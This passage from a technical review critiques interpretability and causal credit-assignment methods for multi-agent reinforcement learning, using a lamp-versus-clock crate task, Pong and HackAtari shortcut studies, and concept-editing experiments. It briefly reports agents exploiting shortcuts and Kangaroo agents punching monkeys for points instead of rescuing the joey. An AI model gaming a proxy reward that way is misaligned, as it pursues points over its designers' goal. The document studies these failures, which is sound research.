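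The paper is also inconsistent about what it measures. Its algorithm shares steps with mask values of 0.5 or less as critical, but an appendix defines critical steps as those above the threshold. It first treats a larger loss of reward as a sign that a method has found the important steps, but later praises MAGIC-MASK for the smallest loss. The other methods' scores for policy stability are identical to two decimal places in all four environments, which is surprising for such different games. These problems make the reported advantage hard to trust.

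Even if these scores were reliable, they wouldn't distinguish the lamp team from the clock team. If agent 1 acts at random at step 5, the expected reward in either team is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, a loss of 55%. The two agents in each team also behave identically, so their similarity would be perfect whether they watch the lamp or count.

### A blind test with lamp teams and clock teams

Poupart and colleagues call for robust ways to evaluate explanations, since researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare them with. In the crate task, a planted cue supplies one. The auditor could run the test as follows:

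1. Flip a coin for each of 20 teams to decide how to train it. For a lamp team, the crate becomes ready at a random step and the lamp lights with it. For a clock team, the crate is always ready at step 5, but the lamp lights at random. All the agents receive both the lamp and the step number.
2. Check each team in secret episodes where the lamp and the usual schedule disagree. Following the thresholds in the X-ray study, keep a lamp team only if it follows the lamp more than 85% of the time, and a clock team only if it does so less than 10% of the time. Replace any team that fails.
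3. Freeze the agents and record ordinary episodes, in which the lamp lights at step 5. Train any separate mixing networks and masks on these recordings, so that the displays don't differ simply because they learned from different episodes.
4. Give an analyst the displays from every step, without the team's training history or the secret episodes. The analyst labels each team "lamp" or "clock".
5. Count the correct labels. Each team counts once, however many heatmaps it produces.

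An analyst who guesses will get about 10 right. The probability of getting at least $c$ of $n$ right by guessing is

$$P(X \geq c) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

With 20 teams, an analyst who guesses at random has about a 5.8% chance of getting at least 14 right and a 2.1% chance of getting at least 15, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. A moderately useful display could still fail. If it lets the analyst identify each team with 75% accuracy, the chance of reaching 15 is only about 62%. With 40 teams and a pass mark of 26, that chance rises to about 95%.

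Two controls would show whether the test itself works. An analyst who sees the secret episodes should identify every team. An analyst who sees only the actions from the ordinary episodes should do no better than chance, since all the teams behave the same way in those episodes.

Freezing the agents doesn't remove every unwanted clue, because their internal states may still reflect the different training schedules. A stricter version would train every team on the ordinary schedule and use the secret episodes to sort them afterwards. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a reason to expect some variety among these teams. It shows that when two features are closely related, retraining a model can reverse which one ranks as more important, and it reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. But these results concern prediction models, and the crate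 teams might all settle on the lamp, in which case the auditor would have to return to the first version.

Running the test with two analysts would also help. One would know that the choice is between lamp and clock, and the other would have to say what the agents use without being given those options. The second task is closer to a real audit, and the X-ray study suggests that it is much harder.

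For NA²Q, the mask that minimises the loss treats the lamp the same way in both kinds of team, so the expected result is about 10 out of 20. The papers that introduced NA²Q, QCoFr, DA6-X, EMAI and MAGIC-MASK don't report such a blind test, although training 20 pairs of agents on a task this small would take little computing power.

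## Examine claims that training removed spurious correlations

Designers sometimes say that their training method has dealt with misleading correlations. Liu and colleagues make this claim for NA²Q, and *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* makes it for QCoFr. Both claims are about a correlation between the global state and the joint value, which concerns the credits, so an auditor can't conclude from them that the agents don't rely on cues like the clock.

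### Two problems with the same name

Most mixing networks calculate credits from the state of the whole environment. The argument is that training can set these credits wrongly if the state and the joint value are also linked in some other way. That would be a fault in the mixing network, whereas reliance on a spurious cue is a fault in the agent's own network.

Correcting the credits doesn't necessarily remove the cue. VDN's credits don't depend on the state, so they can't become spuriously correlated with it, but VDN could still train a team that relies on the clock. A better mixing network changes how agents share the training error, but it doesn't add episodes in which the lamp and the clock don't match.

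Agents can even create a spurious cue through their own behaviour, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call *policy confounding*. In their maze, a single agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It always knows its location and can remember the signal. To predict its reward in general, it needs both the signal $x_0$ and its location $l_t$. But once it always goes up after green and down after purple, its location reveals the signal, and it can forget what it saw:

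$$\text{needed in general: } (x_0, l_t) \qquad\qquad \text{needed on its usual paths: } l_t$$

Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made trained agents slide from one path to the other. Average returns fell because the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. This directly tests whether the agents relied on their location, since the ice breaks the correlation between location and signal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five other studies that report evidence of policy confounding.

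More exploration could remove the maze agent's habit but leave the clock team's intact, because the two cues have different origins. Wandering around the maze would break the link between location and signal, but nothing the clock team does can change when the crate becomes ready.

### Confounding and backdoor adjustment

Suppose a warehouse has a fan, and someone wants to know whether running it helps a team lift crates. These are invented results for 200 crates:

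| | Fan on | Fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Light crates | 80 crates, 90% lifted | 20 crates, 90% lifted |
| Heavy crates | 20 crates, 40% lifted | 80 crates, 40% lifted |
| All crates | 80% lifted | 50% lifted |

Among crates of the same weight, the fan makes no difference to the success rate. The overall success rate is 30 percentage points higher with the fan on because the supervisor ran it more often for light crates, with which the team succeeds more often. Weight is a *confounder*, a common cause of the fan's use and the team's success. The route fan ← weight → success is called a *backdoor path* because it starts with an arrow pointing into the fan.

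*Backdoor adjustment* removes the false effect by comparing like with like. If $X$ is the treatment, $Y$ the outcome and $Z$ the variable to adjust for, then

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z)$$

Half of the crates are light, so the adjusted success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% whether the fan is on or off. The raw rates instead weight the crates by $P(Z = z \mid X = x)$, and 80% of crates are light when the fan is on, compared with 20% when it is off.

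In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the conditions under which this formula is valid. $Z$ must block every backdoor path and must not include any effect of the treatment. To see why effects are excluded, suppose that crates are ready half the time and a faulty lamp gives the wrong signal 10% of the time. The joint value is 10 when the agents see a lit lamp and 0 when they see a dark one. It averages 9 when crates are ready and 1 when they aren't, so readiness raises the value by 8. Adjusting for the lamp gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 in both cases, which removes the real effect because readiness affects the value through the lamp.

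### The causal graph of Deconfounded Value Decomposition

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to credits. Their method, DVD, can be added to mixing networks such as those of QMIX and QPLEX. It assumes two routes between the state $s$ and the joint value:

$$\text{through the credits } K:\; s \to K \to Q_{tot} \qquad\qquad \text{backdoor path:}\; s \leftarrow E \to \tau \to Q_{tot}$$

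Here $\tau$ stands for all the agents' histories, including their current observations. $E$ is the environment, which Li and colleagues define broadly enough to include the neural networks. Since nobody can record all of $E$, they propose adjusting for the histories:

$$P(Q_{tot} \mid do(s)) = \sum_\tau P(Q_{tot} \mid s, \tau)\, P(\tau)$$

This is valid if the graph is right, but the graph leaves out an arrow from the state to the histories. The paper defines the task with an observation function $O(s, i)$, which generates agent $i$'s observation from the state. The current observation is therefore an effect of the treatment, like the faulty lamp, and Pearl's criterion rules it out.

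One of two ways to repair the argument is to adjust only for what the agents had recorded *before* the current observation. Their earlier actions helped produce the current state, so this part of the history can confound the comparison.

The other reading is that $do(s)$ changes only the copy of the state that enters the mixing network, leaving the world and the agents' observations unchanged. The treatment then no longer affects the histories, and the formula isolates the effect through the credits, which is the effect Li and colleagues want to estimate. This seems the fairest reading of their proposal. It also means an auditor doesn't need the statistics, because they can feed the mixing network a different state with the same histories and observe the result.

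The implementation also departs from the formula. Li and colleagues consider it impractical to sample histories, so they connect the agents' internal states in a "trajectory graph" and calculate the credits from this graph and the state. Their equations average the credits over many graphs, drawn in proportion to how often they occur. The network instead applies four or eight attention heads to the graph from the current moment and averages the resulting credits. In the warehouse, this would be like asking eight inspectors to describe the same light crate, when the adjustment also needs descriptions of heavy ones. The credits take more of the agents' histories into account, but the network doesn't perform a backdoor adjustment.

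### NA²Q's intervention formula

NA²Q adjusts for $z$, the short random codes that its encoder computes from the agents' histories:

$$P(Q_{tot} \mid I(s)) = \sum_z P(Q_{tot} \mid s, z)\, P(z)$$

$I(s)$ denotes an intervention on the state. The encoder's input includes the current observation, so $z$ is also partly an effect of the state. This objection would not apply if we read the intervention as a change to the mixing network's copy of the state, but two others would remain.

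The code $z$ may not block the backdoor path. Each individual value depends on the agent's full history, but $z$ is a compressed version of that history. Any information lost in compression can still link the state to the joint value.

The published pseudocode also never averages over $P(z)$. At each step, it draws one code for each agent from that agent's current history and uses it to set the credits. The random draw only adds noise around the current code, so each state still appears with the codes that normally accompany it, just as the raw warehouse figures pair "fan on" with mostly light crates. To follow the formula, the designers would have to pair each recorded state with codes from many other moments and average the results.

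Liu and colleagues also say that this construction helps diagnose whether an agent avoids "the negative influence of focusing on irrelevant input information". That claim is about how the agent itself uses its observations. The formula can't support it because the formula contains neither the agent's choice of action nor any change to what the agent observes.

### What QCoFr's information bottleneck keeps

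QCoFr also uses the agents' histories to set credits, but first passes them through an information bottleneck. This component turns the agents' internal states $h$ into a summary $m$, and training favours summaries that maximise

$$I(m; u^*) - \beta\, I(m; h)$$

The first term rewards information that predicts $u^*$, which the paper calls the optimal action. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises everything the summary retains about the internal state. In training, however, $u^*$ can only come from the agents' own current values. The information the bottleneck keeps, which the paper describes as "task-relevant", is therefore whatever predicts the agents' choices, including a spurious cue that drives them.

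We can calculate this for the clock team. Suppose an agent's internal state holds only the step number, from 1 to 5. That is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, of which 0.72 are needed to predict whether the agent lifts. With $\beta = 0.1$, three possible summaries score as follows:

| Summary | Bits that predict the action | Bits kept from the internal state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
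| Whether it is step 5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| The exact step number | 0.72 | 2.32 | 0.49 |

The best summary leaves out which of the four waiting steps the agent is on and keeps the signal that makes the agent lift. In the lamp team, the best summary would record whether the lamp is lit. In training episodes, both summaries amount to "lift now" at step 5 and "wait" otherwise, so an auditor who inspected them would learn what the agent is about to do but not which cue it uses.

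The bottleneck's summary goes to the mixing network, while the agent computes its individual values from the full internal state, so the bottleneck doesn't filter the information behind the agent's decision either.

The paper's causal explanation is also confused. It calls the global state an unobserved confounder that is a common cause of the global state and the joint value. This makes the state a cause of itself. The state also isn't unobserved, because the mixing network receives it as an input. Li and colleagues, whom the paper cites for this point, had identified the environment as the confounder.

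### What win rates can support

The evidence for all three methods is mostly that teams do better with them. With six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, DVD raised QMIX's win rate, averaged over ten random seeds, from about 10% to 50%. But QMIX did slightly worse with DVD when three Stalkers faced five Zealots, and DVD made almost no difference in the corridor scenario.

Li and colleagues use the same theory to explain both the gains and the failures. They infer "a serious spurious relationship" from a big improvement in Aloha, a game in which neighbours must avoid sending messages at the same time. Where QMIX got worse, they suspect that the bias was small to begin with. They never measured the bias separately, so almost any result would fit their theory.

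Their ablation, which removes or reduces parts of the method, has a similar problem. On one StarCraft map, adding DVD to QPLEX improved performance a little with one attention head, more with four and most with eight. They attribute the single head's gain to extra information about the histories and the further gains to the removal of confounding. But extra heads also give the mixing network more capacity, which could produce the same pattern.

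When Liu and colleagues replaced the codes in NA²Q's credit calculation with the global state, the agents did "slightly worse" on three difficult maps. Either the supposed bias did little harm or the codes didn't remove much of it. Even the slight drop may not be due to the bias, because the replacement also removed all information about the agents' histories from the credit calculation. QCoFr learned faster and won more often with its bottleneck than without it, but removing the bottleneck also removes an extra training signal.

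Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to be careful with such comparisons. They replaced the state in the mixing network with random noise or with zeros. These are the average returns in one StarCraft-style battle after tuning:

| Input in place of the state | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real state) | 15.8 | 16.2 |
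| Random noise | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Zeros | 14.7 | 18.3 |

When zeros replace the state, the credits can't reflect any link with it, spurious or real. QPLEX did better with zeros, and QMIX did slightly worse. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that noise in the joint value may help by making agents explore more. If someone had presented the noise as a way to remove confounding, QPLEX's higher return would have seemed to confirm that it worked.

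They also prove that using the state in QMIX and QPLEX adds no bias compared with versions that don't use it, because the design keeps the state from influencing which action an agent ranks highest. This weakens the case that the state was misleading the agents' choices, but it doesn't show that the credits are correct.

Such an ablation can show that a component helps teams win on the maps tested. To show that it corrects the credits, researchers would need a task with a known confounder and known correct credits. Win rates are even weaker evidence of which information agents rely on. In several of the original StarCraft scenarios, teams can win while observing little more than the current timestep, so a component that helped agents learn a fixed sequence of actions faster would also raise the win rate. This is less of a concern for QCoFr's results on SMACv2, where starting positions vary,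 but the agents could still rely on other cues that hold throughout the benchmark.

### Newer causal methods

*Causality-Aware Efficient Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a more elaborate method, CEE. It runs a causal discovery algorithm on recorded play to estimate how strongly each feature of the global state affects the reward, then hides the weakest features from the mixing network but leaves the agents' own observations unchanged. In the crate task, CEE might correctly hide the step number from the mixing network while both agents kept counting steps.

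CEE also estimates how strongly each agent's actions affect the reward, and uses these weights $M_i$ in a *causal entropy*:

$$\mathcal{H}_c = -\sum_i M_i\, \pi(a_i \mid s) \log \pi(a_i \mid s)$$

Adding this term to the training objective encourages exploration most in the agents whose actions seem to matter most. The weights measure how much each agent contributes, not what information it relies on.

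CEE's average win rate over 12 SMACv2 scenarios was 55.9%, compared with 50.9% for the next-best method. Cao and colleagues also removed each component of CEE in turn and compared win rates. They didn't test whether the agents had stopped relying on irrelevant features, and they left the causal role of agents' observations to future work.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) present a method that aims to separate an agent's skill from luck, and they compare its credits with the known causes of the reward. This comparison is better evidence for claims about credits than a win rate is. In the crate task, however, a ready crate and two agents lifting together cause the reward, whichever cue the agents use to decide when to lift.

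## Change the information and watch the behaviour

The most direct way to test whether an agent relies on a piece of information is to change that information and record what the agent does. In the crate task, this means making the lamp and the step number disagree, which they never do in training.

### How to run the test

The auditor first names the feature to test and its strongest rival, meaning another cue that could produce the same behaviour. For the crate teams these are the lamp and the step number. The procedure is then:

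1. Freeze the policy and pick a recorded history in which the feature might matter.
2. Copy the history and change the feature in the copy, leaving the rival and everything else as it was.
3. Run the agent on both versions and compare its actions.
4. Repeat this over many histories and for each agent separately. Then do the same with a *control feature* that is just as visible but should play no role, such as the colour of the crate.
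5. Make the same change in live episodes and compare the team's returns.

If $\pi_i(a \mid h)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a$ after history $h$, the average effect of setting feature $M$ to a new value $m'$ over $N$ histories is

$$\Delta_i(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a} \big|\,\pi_i(a \mid h_n) - \pi_i(a \mid h_n, do(M = m'))\,\big|$$

For agents that always take their highest-valued action, this is the share of histories in which the action changes. The feature's effect should clearly exceed the control's.

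The auditor needs the actions as well as the return. Suppose the lamp looks dark to both lamp agents at step 5 only, while the crate stays ready. Both agents wait, see the lamp at step 6 and lift, so the team still earns the usual 10 points even though both agents relied on the lamp. If the lamp looks dark only to agent 1, agent 2 lifts by itself at step 5 and the team ends with 9 points.

Averages can also hide a decisive moment. Showing the lamp team a dark lamp throughout steps 1 to 5 changes only one action in five, because the lamp is dark anyway at the first four steps, but that action earns the reward. It is better to report effects separately for different kinds of situation.

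### The lamp team and the clock team

When the auditor darkens the lamp at step 5, the lamp team stops lifting and the clock team lifts as usual. Lighting the lamp at step 3 makes the lamp team lift too early, while the clock team keeps waiting.

Changing the step number takes more care. If the agents receive it as an input, the auditor can overwrite it. If they count in their internal state, the auditor can replace the state an agent carries into step 5 with the one it carried into step 3. The agent has seen only a dark lamp before either step, so the swap changes the count without changing what the agent remembers about the lamp. The clock team now waits at step 5, and the lamp team still lifts. Researchers call this kind of swap *activation patching*. Poupart and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for trained teams because they don't require a special architecture.

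### What to put in the feature's place

The simplest replacement is zero, but zero can itself carry information, as it can in deletion tests. Using random noise avoids having to pick a single value, though it can produce readings that no sensor would give.

*Resampling* takes the replacement from another recorded episode, so the feature keeps a realistic value. The result depends on which step the replacement comes from. If the auditor takes the new lamp reading from a random step between 1 and 5, it is dark four times out of five, and the lamp team doesn't lift in those cases. If the auditor takes it from step 5 of another episode, it is always lit and the team's behaviour doesn't change. Matching the replacement too closely to the original situation therefore hides the team's reliance on the lamp.

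A realistic edit changes the environment rather than the observation values. For example, the auditor could unplug the lamp and let the agents' sensors produce the new observation. This keeps related features consistent with one another, but it may change several of them at once.

None of these choices fully answers the objection that unnatural inputs cause odd behaviour. A lit lamp at step 3 never occurred in training, and a real network might respond to it in a way unrelated to how it normally works. The problem is unavoidable when cues always coincided in training, because any input that separates them is new to the agent. The auditor can't rule out an odd response, but if several replacement values for a feature have the same effect, and equally unfamiliar changes to a control feature have none, reliance on the first feature is the better explanation.

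### When is a cue relevant?

The test shows that the clock team relies on the step number, but not whether that is a mistake. In a warehouse where a timer releases every crate at step 5 and the lamp is faulty, the step number would be the better cue. The measured reliance would be the same in both warehouses, so the auditor has to know the task or run the frozen team where the two cues conflict.

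For the second option, let the crate become ready at a random step from 1 to 10, with each step equally likely, and let both the crate and the lamp stay that way. The lamp team lifts as soon as the lamp lights and always earns 10. The clock team still lifts once, at step 5. Half the time the crate is ready by then and the team earns 10, and otherwise it loses 1 point and never tries again:

$$\tfrac{5}{10} \times 10 + \tfrac{5}{10} \times (-1) = 4.5$$

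The details of the new environment matter. If each crate were ready for only a single step, the clock team would average just 0.1.

Testing agents in a changed environment shows how much return they lose because of a habit, but a low return could also come from agents that are confused by anything new. Replacing a partner, as Tessera and colleagues did in the Prediction Game, also counts as changing the environment. Editing one feature shows which cue the habit depends on.

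### The Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

A well-documented single-agent case comes from Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose decisions they could read as a decision tree. In one decision shown in the paper, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and the opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball.

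The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. When Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball flickers on screen, so the paddle may be a more reliable signal than the ball.

They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps for the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed sensible, but the maps did not show that the agents would fail if one of the three was hidden.

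A missing paddle is unfamiliar to the agent, so this first edit is open to the objection about unnatural inputs. That objection is weaker against a second edit, LazyEnemy, which keeps everything visible but makes the opponent stand still after returning the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The opponent's position therefore stops tracking the ball's just when the agent has to position its paddle. Hiding the opponent or altering its movement lowered the agent's performance.

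These edits show that the agents rely on the opponent's paddle. Testing whether they also use the ball would require moving it while the opponent's paddle stays on its normal course.

Delfosse and colleagues also retrained the readable agents without the opponent in their inputs. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. So the ball had always been a sufficient cue, but the training reward did not favour using it.

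Whether the opponent's paddle counts as a spurious cue depends on which opponents the agent will face. Following the paddle works almost perfectly against this one program but fails against an opponent that moves differently.

#### Making the game easier

A lower score in a changed game might only mean that the new game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variants of Atari games, most of which should be easier for a person. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, one variant stops all the cars. In Frostbite, another lines up the ice floes and holds them still.

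They tested agents from several training methods on about 30 variants of 17 games, and every type of agent scored lower overall. For 15 games they also recruited about 130 people, who practised the original game, then played it for 15 minutes and one variant for another 15. People improved on 13 of the games, got slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms Pac-Man, where the variant has a different maze. IMPALA, the deep-learning method that handled the changes best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

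Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human comparison rules out greater difficulty as the main explanation for the agents' failures in most of these games. But a network that has never seen a stationary car might fail in front of one even if it never used the cars' movement as a shortcut, whereas people already know about parked cars from outside the game.

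An agent may also have learned a goal other than the intended one. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey, but agents learn to punch monkeys because it earns more points. A variant without active monkeys removes that source of points, so an agent can score lower there without having misread anything. The Pong result is more informative because it comes from identifying one cue, explaining why that cue worked in training and breaking only that link.

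### Editing an agent's concepts

In a team, the interesting information is often something like "my teammate is carrying soup", which may be spread over many observed numbers. A *concept bottleneck* gives the auditor a single place to edit it. The network first estimates a list of named concepts $\hat{c}$ from the observation, then chooses its action from these estimates alone:

$$o_i \;\rightarrow\; \hat{c}_i \;\rightarrow\; a_i$$

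*Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, applied this design to teams. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) gives the full account. The training loss is the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus the error in the predicted concepts, weighted by $\lambda$. The simulator provides the correct concept values. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the agents earned about as much reward as agents without a bottleneck.

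#### What the cooks watched

In the main experiment, two agents cooked and delivered tomato soup in a kitchen with a full set of equipment on each side. Some trained teams divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes and the other handling the dishes. In others, each agent made its own soup. Grupen overwrote all of each agent's estimates about its teammate. The reward collapsed in a team that divided the work and stayed the same in a team that worked separately.

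He then overwrote one concept at a time in the teams that coordinated. Only overwriting the teammate's orientation, the direction it was facing, made a difference. This was surprising because one would expect a cook's behaviour to depend at least as much on where the other cook is and what it is holding.

To check whether an unnatural value had caused the collapse, Grupen recorded which way each teammate usually faced. He took the agent's typical estimate for the most common direction and used versions of it pointing in each of the four directions. The reward collapsed whether or not the direction was familiar, which is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. But a familiar direction can still be unfamiliar in combination with what the teammate is doing, for instance when it appears to face away from the pot it is filling.

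Similar edits revealed the roles of two red agents in a game of capture the flag. One did worse after edits to its estimates of itself, its own flag and the blue attacker. The other did worse after edits to its estimates of either flag or any other player. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, and a recording of the game confirmed this.

Grupen also takes the absence of an effect as evidence that agents aren't explicitly coordinating. That is right if "coordinating" means using information about the teammate, but the absence of an effect doesn't show whether an agent contributes. The lamp agents never look at each other, so editing what one believes about the other would have no effect, even though neither can lift the crate alone.

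#### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept's name describes what the designers trained it to predict, but its value may also carry other information. If an agent's estimate that its teammate faces north is 0.93 when the soup is ready and 0.97 when it isn't, the rest of the network can use the difference to tell whether the soup is ready. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. An auditor who overwrites the orientation estimate then also removes that information about the soup.

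Grupen tested for leakage by replacing all the estimates with the true values, which would remove any hidden message. In Clean Up, a game about keeping a river clean so that apples grow, the reward fell slightly, and he concludes there is some leakage but not much. Part of the drop could also have occurred because the policy had learned to act on uncertain estimates and was then given exact values.

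This check doesn't cover the orientation result, which comes from the kitchen. Grupen also trained a version of the kitchen agents in which the reward couldn't influence the concept estimates, and these agents earned about as much reward. Repeating the orientation edit on them would show whether the cooks actually use their teammate's orientation.

Correcting only some concepts can make performance worse. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which replaces concept estimates with correct values, a team given only some of the corrections won less often than with none. One plausible reason is that the policy had adapted to errors that usually occur together, so a partly corrected list differed more from its usual inputs than a consistently wrong one did. Delfosse and colleagues note that the design also has an optional layer that passes extra information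 around the concepts. When this layer is on, editing the concepts can't remove all the information available to the agent.

Even without leakage, overwriting a concept can fail to distinguish the two teams in the crate task. Suppose both teams have a concept called "crate ready". In training, the crate is always ready at step 5, so the clock team's network can estimate this concept perfectly by counting steps. Overwriting it with "not ready" stops both teams from lifting, so both seem to rely on readiness. To tell them apart, the auditor must change the lamp itself and watch both the estimate and the action. The clock team's estimate of "crate ready" stays high at step 5 even when the lamp is dark.

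### Learned concepts in CMQ and ELV

Naming concepts and supplying correct values takes work, and two recent methods try to learn the concepts instead.

Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put 16 concepts into the mixing network. Their method, CMQ, computes from the global state a probability $\hat{p}_k$ that concept $k$ is active. It uses this probability to blend two versions of a value term, then adds up the terms with attention-based credits:

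$$Q_{tot} = f(s) + \sum_k \alpha_k \big(\hat{p}_k \tilde{Q}_k^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_k)\,\tilde{Q}_k^{-}\big)$$

Ge and colleagues say that an expert can correct a mistaken concept after training, for example by raising $\hat{p}_k$ from 0.1 to 1. But the trained agents act without the mixing network, so the correction changes the estimated joint value but not the agents' actions.

It is also unclear what the expert would correct. The abstract calls each concept a supervised vector, but the training loss contains only the error in the joint value, so nothing ties a concept to a human meaning. None of the interpretability results shows what happens after an edit. They include a heatmap for one randomly chosen concept, a chart of the agents' contributions and plots in which the concepts form clusters.

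ELV, from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, is a better candidate because its concepts sit inside each agent's individual value. An edit can therefore change what the agent does. Each agent has 16 concept slots, and each slot blends a "present" and an "absent" vector, both of which depend on the agent's internal state $h$:

$$c_k = p_k\, c_k^{+}(h) + (1 - p_k)\, c_k^{-}(h)$$

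The individual value is computed from a weighted sum of the slots. Sun and colleagues label the slots after training. A decoder reconstructs the observation from the concepts, and a matching procedure pairs each group of observed features with one slot that affects how those features are reconstructed.

They then fixed one slot's $p_k$ at 0 or 1 while a trained team fought the familiar battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots. Each setting ran for ten episodes. The unedited team won all its episodes.

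| Slot's label | Win rate with $p_k = 0$ | Win rate with $p_k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The large drops are real effects, but the small ones could be luck, since a team that wins 90% of its battles has a 35% chance of winning ten in a row. Ellis and colleagues had earlier found that a network could predict the joint value in this battle almost as well with every unit's features hidden. But the collapse after edits to some enemy slots suggests that the agents need something in those slots to win.

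We can't be sure what that something is, because a label only describes what the *decoder* can read from a slot. The unit-type slot is a useful control because all the allies in this battle are Stalkers and all the enemies are Zealots, so unit type never varies and can't guide any decision. Yet the team won two or three fewer battles out of ten when that slot was edited. If this isn't chance, either the slot carries other information or the edit itself disrupts the network.

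Leakage is easy in this design because nothing forces a slot to drop information that doesn't match its label. The 16 slots hold 256 numbers in total, 16 each, and the network computes them from an internal state of only 64 numbers. Setting $p_k$ to 0 doesn't delete the slot's information either, because the "absent" vector also depends on the internal state and could still contain the enemy's position.

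Editing one agent's slot can also change a teammate's values, because ELV weights each agent's slots using a summary of every agent's concepts. A lower win rate therefore doesn't show whose behaviour changed. To find out, the auditor would edit one agent at a time and record each agent's next action. The auditor could then test the slot's label as well by moving enemy 3 on the map and checking whether its slot and the agents' actions change accordingly.

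### When either cue is enough

So far, each crate team has used a single cue. An agent could also lift when *either* the lamp is lit or the count has reached five, or only when *both* are true. In ordinary training episodes, all four kinds of team behave identically. The table shows how each kind responds to single edits and what average return it gets when the crate becomes ready at a random step from 1 to 10 and stays ready.

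| Team lifts on | Step 5, lamp darkened | Step 5, count set to 3 | Step 3, lamp lit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Waits | Lifts | Lifts | 10 |
| Clock | Lifts | Waits | Waits | 4.5 |
| Either cue | Lifts | Lifts | Lifts | 9.5 |
| Both cues | Waits | Waits | Waits | 5 |

At step 5, changing only the lamp or only the clock doesn't affect the either-cue team, so an auditor who stopped there would conclude that the team uses neither. Changing both at once makes the team wait. Lighting the lamp at step 3 also shows that the team uses the lamp, because the count doesn't trigger the lift at that step. For the both-cues team, either single edit at step 5 changes the behaviour, but lighting the lamp at step 3 has no effect. The auditor should therefore repeat the test both in situations where the agent acts and in situations where it holds back.

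The average return would be a poor guide here. The either-cue team averages 9.5, almost as much as the lamp team, even though it lifts too early whenever the crate isn't ready by step 5.

Removing a cue and retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the new agents may learn to use a substitute. When Grupen trained cooks without the orientation concept, their coordination came to depend on whether the teammate had soup, although editing the soup concept alone had made no difference in the original teams. The retraining result shows that the soup cue was good enough to coordinate by, but not that the original cooks used it as a backup.

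Edits to frozen agents avoid this, but the number of feature combinations grows quickly. Thirty features form 435 pairs and many more larger groups. The auditor can start with features that carried nearly the same information in training, such as the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, and change them together before changing each one alone.

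## Apply the checks to teams of language models

Many newer teams consist of language models that send each other text. One model might plan, another search the web and a third write code, and each reads the others' messages before adding its own. The agents' contributions are these messages, which anyone can read. Such teams often have no individual values or mixing network, so the auditor has no credits or masks to inspect.

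Language models also make it easier for the auditor to control what information each agent has. A foraging agent sees whatever is nearby, but a language model's private information about a case can be a few sentences in its prompt. The auditor can choose which agent holds a fact, and can delete or rewrite that fact without changing anything else.

### Blaming an agent and a step

When a team fails, developers increasingly give the transcript to another language model and ask which agent made the mistake, and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the right answer as the earliest *decisive error*. A step is a decisive error if an intervention that replaces it with a correct action, and adjusts the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success.

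The Who&When dataset contains failures from 127 teams. Its labels are the judgments of three experts, who spent about 84 hours reading the logs to decide which agent and step were to blame, without rerunning the teams. With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for naming the agent agreed with the experts 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step agreed 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have agreed about 21% of the time on the agent and 12% on the step.

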